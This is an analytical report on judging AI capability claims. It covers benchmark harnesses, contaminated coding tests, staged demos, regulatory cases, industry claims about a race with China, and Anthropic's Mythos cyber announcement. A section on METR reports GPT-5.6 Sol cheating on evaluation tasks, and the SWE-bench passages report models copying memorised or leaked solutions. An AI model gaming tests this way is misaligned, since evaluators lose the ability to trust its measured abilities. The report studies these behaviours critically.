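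Several things had changed between the two tests. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had adjusted the released model to be cheaper and more generally useful, and Epoch had used an updated set of problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize, a foundation that runs different reasoning tests, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from changes to the model and how much from the smaller computing budget.

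OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that was consistent with Epoch's result, but the 25% figure got the attention. For an intelligence analyst, about 10% is the better guide to what a customer could do in April 2025, while 25% may be closer to what OpenAI could achieve in its own laboratory with little concern for cost.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* also explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the solutions too, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was preparing for independent testing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about these arrangements. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch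 for it until it had run its own test.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's Astra model with two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort:

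| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and retains only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories. Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

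OpenAI had made the case for its own settings five weeks before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard test discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. With OpenAI's settings, the score of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Customers use those settings, so the higher scores are arguably more realistic. ARC Prize wants a fair comparison between companies, which a test with each company's own features can't provide.

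OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. Much of the press then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW also printed the comparison without that caveat. The mismatched figures show nearly a thirteenfold improvement. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement is eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings for both, it is about 2.6-fold, although Sol's 38.3% is from the public games and Astra's score is from a set that ARC Prize withholds. Astra is much better than Sol in all three comparisons, but an analyst projecting the next improvement would get very different answers depending on which one they used.

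The scoring scale can also mislead readers. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but the score also measures how few actions a player takes. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The comparison "humans 100%, Astra 62.7%" therefore mixes two different measures and doesn't show that Astra is well below the average person. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

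At a briefing on Astra, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

Astra's other published scores kept changing after launch. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points and that the fixes gave its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also said late changes were normal. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that rerunning a test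 under different conditions is quick and helps with marketing.

OpenAI's footnotes disclosed that each score was "the maximum at any effort". The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, the same as ARC Prize's Provider Adapter result at maximum effort, while the launch figure matches the result at high effort. Choosing the best-scoring effort level added only about one point here, but the same rule could add more on a noisier test.

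An independent ranking isn't always steadier. At launch, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 61 on its general index, level with the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Artificial Analysis then revised the index with harder tasks, and by 7 September Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place, though neither model had changed.

### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI writes software. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model is given a description of each problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI helped build the Verified version in 2024 but stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

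The company had software engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs because they required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. If those 82 problems are close to impossible, a model with no inside knowledge can score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. An analyst might have read this as AI progress slowing down, when models were running out of problems they could fairly solve.

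Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. The problems and their official repairs are on the public internet, where companies collect training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of some problems or repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's later history.

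OpenAI also had a stake here, because the 80.9% score belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, a rival's model. But it reported leaks in its own models too, and anyone can inspect the flawed problems it listed.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. The company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human oversight found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

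An 80.3% score is suspiciously high for a benchmark in which 30% of tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes. That leaves nearly 25% with faults that should mostly make a model fail, so a model without help would struggle to score much above 75%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories. Some of the apparent progress was therefore probably copying, though no one has published an estimate of how much.

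### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a research group that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks instead of doing them as intended. METR (2026) published three estimates:

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
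|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None quoted |

The first figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, so this was not a neutral compromise.

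METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Even an independent tester can rely partly on information from the company it is testing.

Suppose a government would respond to a rival's model only if the model could do a week's work, or 40 hours, without help. The standard estimate puts the model below that threshold, and the other two put it above. If a report quotes only one of the three estimates, the choice of estimate in effect decides whether the government responds.

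### Staged and disputed demonstrations

A benchmark at least has rules. A company that films a demonstration chooses the task, the number of takes and what to cut.

Google launched its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video in which a person talks, draws and makes hand gestures while the model replies aloud, apparently in real time. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported the next day that no live conversation had taken place. Google had given the model still images from the footage with written prompts, and later added the voice. In the video, the model sees three hand gestures and recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors unprompted. Google's post for developers shows that the model received the three pictures together, with a hint that it was looking at a game.

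Google's launch video for Gemini showed real answers from the model, although Google had shortened them. The video exaggerated the model's speed and how little help it needed, both of which would matter to a foreign military assessing a system that had to react to live images. At the same launch, Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on a general-knowledge test with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but Gemini had used a more elaborate method of answering. When both used the simpler method, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, according to Google's technical report.

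In March 2024 Cognition, an American start-up, introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer. One video appeared to show it earning money from a job on Upwork, a website for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, looked up the job. The customer had asked for instructions for running software on a rented server, which Devin didn't deliver. Brown found that Devin spent much of its time fixing errors in code it had written. He did the work in about half an hour, while timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had taken more than six hours.

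Brown accepted that Devin had done what the footage showed, but objected to the description of it as paid freelance work. He tested only one task, which he repeated himself. After Cognition opened Devin to customers, researchers at Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks. They reported in January 2025 that it had completed three, failed at 14 and produced unclear results on the other three. Coding systems have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence about later versions.

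### Mathematical claims

Exaggerated AI claims appear even in mathematics, where anyone with the training can check a proof. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems.

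The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful. But the claim that nobody had solved the problems before was false, and someone had to know the literature to catch that error, because checking the proofs would not have exposed it.

Better-supported results followed within months. In January 2026, two AI systems solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, but added that people had to reconstruct what Erdős meant and that earlier papers contained similar results by similar methods. A computer check can't establish whether the system proved the right statement or whether the result was new.

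A company's own announcement can also be right. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as graded by former medallists OpenAI had chosen. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that Gemini had earned the same score, which the Olympiad's official graders had confirmed. An analyst had more reason to trust Google's announcement at the time, but OpenAI's has held up too, and OpenAI published its model's proofs.

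### False claims and American regulators

Two American agencies punish companies for false statements about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. These are some of their cases:

| Agency and date | Company and claim | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, March 2024 | Delphia: its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
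| SEC, March 2024 | Global Predictions: the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| FTC, September 2024 | DoNotPay: a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the product matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| SEC, January 2025 | Presto Automation: AI that removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders still needed human help | Order to stop, no penalty |
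| FTC, January 2025 | accessiBe: AI that makes any website meet accessibility standards | It didn't do so | $1 million payment |
| SEC, April 2025 | Nate: a shopping app that used AI to complete purchases | Workers overseas completed them by hand | Civil suit against the founder, with parallel criminal charges |
| FTC, April 2025 | Workado: a detector of AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% on general text | Ban on unsupported claims, no payment |

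Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The claims against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, are the government's allegations. According to prosecutors, Nate had raised more than $42 million, a much larger sum than the penalties in the table.

None of these companies was building a frontier model. Most of the cases involved a product that didn't do what the seller said, which investigators can prove from internal records. It would be harder to bring a similar case over o3 or Astra, because OpenAI did obtain the scores and disclosed some of the conditions. Foreign analysts should therefore not treat the lack of such a case as evidence that a laboratory's claims are fair.

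Enforcement is also slow, and policy changes can undo it. The SEC's order against Delphia came almost five years after the first false statement it cited. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI tool for writing reviews, after the Trump administration told it to reconsider cases that might burden AI innovation.

### What an outsider could have detected at the time

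An analyst writing an estimate the week a claim appeared couldn't wait for regulators, but several of these claims came with a clue about their reliability.

| Claim | Clue available at once | Time until an independent correction |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize's table of both harnesses | Same day |
| Google's Gemini video | Google's post for developers | One day |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | The website's definition of "open" | A few days at most |
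| Llama 4's second place | The words "experimental chat version" in Meta's announcement | About a week |
| Devin's freelance job | The customer's request on Upwork | About a month |
| o3's 25% on FrontierMath | Chen's remark about computing settings | Four months |
| Scores on SWE-bench Verified | Problems and repairs on the public internet | About 18 months |

In most rows, an analyst could have found the clue in an hour by reading past the headline to the footnote, the test's own website or the original task. The clue would rarely have given the right number. Chen's remark, for example, was a reason to widen the estimate and wait, because it showed that o3's score depended on heavy computing but not that the released model would score about 10%.

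Corrections took a long time when they needed access to the model or a lot of labour. Epoch could not check o3's FrontierMath score until OpenAI released the model in April 2025. Anyone could look for the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but finding them took teams of engineers, and showing that models had memorised the answers took repeated questioning of the models. A well-funded intelligence agency could do that work on a rival's released models, and some of it needs no secret information.

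Private testing left the least evidence. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's hidden versions only because they had spent months collecting contests from the site. An analyst reading Meta's April 2025 announcement could have noticed the experimental version in the small print but could not have known how many others Meta had tried.

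## Claims that AI companies have put to American officials

American AI companies also make claims about China, some of them directly to the officials who assess it. Unlike DeepSeek, these companies are sources for their own government's estimate of a rival. Customers cannot test a claim about a secret foreign programme, and if an executive makes it in private, investors and journalists do not hear it.

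### The 2017 briefings

The best-documented case became public in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an article about Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, the article says that Altman met American intelligence officials in 2017 and told them China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He also told them OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that he replied "I've heard things" when officials asked for his source, and that he repeated the claim on later occasions.

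Kanchwala reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into the matter concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Futurism says the official concluded that Altman had made it all up, which goes further than the quotation, because a person can believe a claim and still use it as a sales pitch. All three outlets are retelling one article, and the official is anonymous.

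Transformer includes no response from Altman or OpenAI to the allegation. Altman did respond to the article's broader charge that he tells different people what each wants to hear. Farrow said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman admitted to past problems with this, attributed them to being a "people pleaser" and said he had changed. Farrow doubted that Altman was as Machiavellian as some critics claim.

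Suppose the officials had put the chance of a Chinese AGI programme at 5%. The head of a young American company is unlikely to know whether one exists, so an executive looking for public money might report one with probability 0.3 if it existed and 0.25 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the estimate to about 6%. Suppose also that the agencies' search would have found evidence of a real programme with probability 0.7, and misleading evidence of a nonexistent one with probability 0.05. Finding nothing then lowers the estimate to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but under any similar assumptions the search changes the estimate far more than the claim does, so the claim was useful mainly as a reason to search.

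In 2017, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to *China’s Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An interested listener could have exaggerated the plan, but a published plan to lead in AI is very different from a secret crash programme for AGI. No public evidence shows whether Altman had it in mind.

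Altman had already compared AI to the atomic bomb in May 2015, when he emailed Elon Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. Marantz told WNYC Studios that the rival in Altman's story was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. This is some evidence that Altman settled on the pitch before he chose the rival.

### A Manhattan Project for the United States

In its November 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was an American Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. No public record connects this to Altman's briefings. The recommendation assumes that a rival is also racing to AGI, and the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for that "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day the report appeared.

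The commission needed evidence of China's intentions, which are separate from the quality of its models. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, which it calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state effort would require.

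Some of this evidence is more recent than the commission's report, so the case against the recommendation rests partly on hindsight. Public documents are also a poor guide to secret programmes. And there are signs that Beijing treats AI as strategic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. An analyst could reasonably conclude that China wants to lead in AI, but there is much less evidence that the state is racing to build AGI.

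### What the firms wanted

*When the Chips are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) is a historical study of how technology firms have used the argument about a race with China. It traces who made the argument and which policies they were asking for at the time, so it can show a pattern of use but can't measure how much the argument changed any decision. One of its authors summarized the main findings in the Transformer article, drawing on advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns.

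The table gives some of the article's examples. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is the source of the quotation from OpenAI's submission. It also reports that Anthropic and Google invoked competition with China or a "global AI competition" in their policy submissions.

| Who | Claim | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, to the Senate, 2018 | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Lighter regulation |
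| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, to a House subcommittee | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A larger Pentagon AI budget |
| A campaign website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | California's safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
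| OpenAI, to the White House, 2025 | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Freer chip exports |

Anthropic's Amodei and Nvidia draw opposite conclusions about export controls from the same rivalry with China. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. An official could have guessed each company's position just from knowing what it sold, so the position is almost no evidence about China. OpenAI used the rivalry to support every policy proposal in its submission. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in each proposal.

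Most of the claims are predictions or statements about intentions, and only Wang's contains a number. The article doesn't specify whether his figure covers military, state or private spending, which makes a large difference. It also describes American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and Chinese developers spending a fraction of what Western laboratories do. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

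Arguments against American regulation have cited China both as a competitor that would regulate less and as an example of too much regulation. Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that Chinese firms would benefit from a different regulatory regime. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where one speaker cautioned senators against adopting the kind of regulations "that China has put in place". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted "precision regulation" that would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

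Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Zuckerberg was still calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

### Sincere advocates and real progress

None of this shows that the firms were lying. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then launched a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He profits if people share his view, but he has also invested in line with it, which is some evidence that he believes it. However, the fund is betting on a boom in data centres, which would be profitable whether or not China was racing to build AGI.

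Critics of the race argument have ties of their own. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The article discloses this funding and names the organisation among those that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI. Transformer's editor also co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*, so the magazine isn't an independent check on the paper.

Chinese progress has been real, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American export controls made development in China costlier and less certain, and how Chinese firms adapted with models that need less computing and with chips that the rules still allowed. In February 2026 Altman called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and put them near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's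 *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). That assessment is much closer to what independent testers report than his 2017 claim of a secret Manhattan Project was, and it is a reason not to dismiss everything he says about China because of the earlier claim.

Several heads of Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek's, also say they are pursuing AGI, so companies in both countries may be in a race even if Beijing isn't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the view that the race to AGI is mostly between U.S. firms, and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes the same argument. On that view, U.S. companies have described competition among themselves to officials as a contest between nations.

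### Influence on policy and influence on estimates

Plenty of evidence shows that officials adopted the race argument. In January 2025 Axios reported, from private conversations with senior Biden officials, that "every move" was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about the misuse of AI narrowed to China and the "unspecified advantages" it might gain by reaching AGI first. Sweeping controls on chip exports followed in October 2022.

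It is harder to establish how much the companies influenced these policies. The 2025 AI Action Plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster building and more government purchases of AI, much as OpenAI had asked. But the White House officials responsible for AI included a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a former managing director of Scale AI, so the firms may not have needed to persuade anyone. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, a few people from CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the 2022 controls. They were policy researchers rather than company lobbyists, though one had worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which included many industry insiders.

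*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the "cold war" framing because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. In 2019, for instance, US defence secretary Mark Esper was already citing China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms, which can be true even if the firms didn't invent it.

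Officials may also decide on a policy first and cite China as the reason afterwards. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* suggested that in the United States the race is something of an after-the-fact rationalisation, while accepting that people on both sides sincerely believe in it. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI fits this account well. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, then said R1 showed that Trump had been right. Sacks may be correct, but R1 can hardly have been the reason for the decision, since it was released the same day.

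The public record contains almost no evidence on whether company claims have changed an intelligence estimate. The 2017 briefings are the one documented case in which a company's claim about China reached intelligence officials and someone checked it, and the claim failed the check. That is mildly reassuring, but the case became known because an official was willing to talk about a failed claim. A claim that had persuaded the agencies would have gone into a classified document, and nobody would have had much reason to describe it to a reporter as a sales pitch.

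Industry claims may reach officials more easily through bodies that sit between the intelligence agencies and policymakers. Schmidt's commission warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", and the same report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The warning resembles a finding in an intelligence estimate, while the spending increase is a policy request that would benefit the industry many of the commissioners came from. An intelligence agency would normally leave such requests to others, but a legislator reading the commission's report gets both from the same source.

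Analysts have sources on China that don't come through company lobbyists. CSET has built a database and a prototype "watchboard" to track, and perhaps forecast, developments in Chinese AI. An analyst could use such a record to check a claim like Altman's against Chinese research activity within days, although it would miss any programme that Beijing had kept out of the open literature.

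## The Claude Mythos announcement and the governments that reacted to it

In 2017 Altman described to American officials a secret Chinese programme that outsiders could not inspect. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic made alarming claims about its own new model, and finance ministers and central bankers in several countries began responding within days. Outsiders tested the model over the next two months, which makes it possible to compare the first reactions with the later evidence.

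### The announcement

According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026), a configuration error on 26 March exposed thousands of Anthropic's unpublished files, including a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, the most powerful model the company had developed. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

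Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It also warned that these abilities would soon spread, with possibly severe consequences for economies and national security.

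Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The announcement was therefore both a security warning and a sales offer. In it, Anthropic also argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

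### Evidence published and evidence withheld

The same day, Anthropic's researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account that explained a few flaws in full. One was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine with specially built network messages. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, though the researchers said it was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. The maintainers had fixed both, so any competent programmer could check them.

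The researchers gave no details for more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet. The claim of "thousands" therefore rested on 198 of the model's reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues projected that if the remaining reports held up as well, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent its most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a typical sample.

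For some undisclosed flaws, the researchers published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text since April. Until then, the hash reveals nothing about the flaw. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner, so inventing findings would have exposed the company within months. This makes the claim more credible than one that outsiders could never check.

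The researchers also compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser, in a test that Anthropic designed and ran itself. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack) in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

### The first ten days

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Trump administration had little reason to advertise for Anthropic, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was contesting in court. Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Anthropic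 had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with officials but no such agreement.

The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. On 12 April Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that the global monetary system was not ready for AI's growing risks, as AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026) reported. At the IMF's spring meetings that week, Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank said that Mythos "could be really bad" in the wrong hands. Finance chiefs from the G7 group of large, rich economies discussed an international framework for governing AI.

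These officials had very little first-hand knowledge of the model. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reported that the US Treasury's technology team was still seeking access to it about a week after Bessent had warned the banks about it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, and other experts did not know enough to judge how large an advance it was, and the head of one European bank had only been promised a briefing. American officials had heard more. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed several of them before the launch, including the government's cybersecurity agency, but these briefings gave Anthropic's own account of the model.

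Officials outside the United States treated Washington's urgency as evidence. The Star reported that news of Bessent's meeting helped put foreign officials and bankers on high alert. A central bank that counted the announcement, the Treasury meeting and the IMF warning as three separate indications would have counted one company's claim three times. The claim also led some officials to raise their estimates of what rival states might soon have. They reasoned that if an American company could build such a model, a company in a hostile country probably could too, and would give no warning.

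Governments' first responses to the Mythos announcement were reasonable. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington, so a meeting was easy to arrange, and a government can justify an easy precaution against an unlikely threat. The advice to repair software quickly would have been sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated. But David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said on a podcast that Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it launched products.

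### The sceptics and their own interests

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played". His first objection was that the Firefox test ran with the browser's sandbox turned off. A sandbox keeps hostile code from reaching the rest of the computer, and an attacker would normally have to escape it. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an article that reported a 72% success rate for Mythos Preview against Firefox without mentioning the missing defences.

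The objection is correct, but it matters more for the 181 exploits than for the comparison with Opus 4.6, which had the same easier task. Carlini and colleagues also described a separate exploit that combined four flaws in a web browser and escaped its sandboxes. They didn't name the browser, so outsiders couldn't verify the claim in April.

Marcus's second objection was that models anyone can download could already do much of the same work. The best evidence came from Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published by the security company AISLE. Fort gave eight small, cheap models only the flawed function from FreeBSD, another operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a serious mistake, and all eight spotted the flaw. The OpenBSD mistake was harder, and only one model fully worked it out. Fort acknowledged that his test did not show that such models could find and exploit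 a flaw on their own.

A reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and repaired code. Three flagged both versions every time, so their warnings had a likelihood ratio of 1 and were no evidence of a flaw. Only one model was right in every run.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), describes a stricter test by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the right function. AISLE did better with a tool that scans an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly found the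 FreeBSD flaw with very small models, along with new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

The critics also had a stake in the matter. AISLE sells a product that finds and repairs flaws, so it benefits if customers think they don't need Mythos. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who called the announcement marketing hype and cited AISLE's research, advises the company. The critics' claims also changed in retelling. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* wrongly credited Fort's small-model test to the chief executive of Hugging Face and said it covered all the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, when Fort had tested only two.

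Anthropic had a clear financial motive for hype. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that the programme's expansion coincided with a confidential filing for a stock-market listing and a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. Withholding the model from the public is weak evidence of its abilities, because a company with an ordinary model could do the same and so avoid scrutiny. But Anthropic also gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and have expert security teams, so exaggerating would be much harder.

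### The British tests

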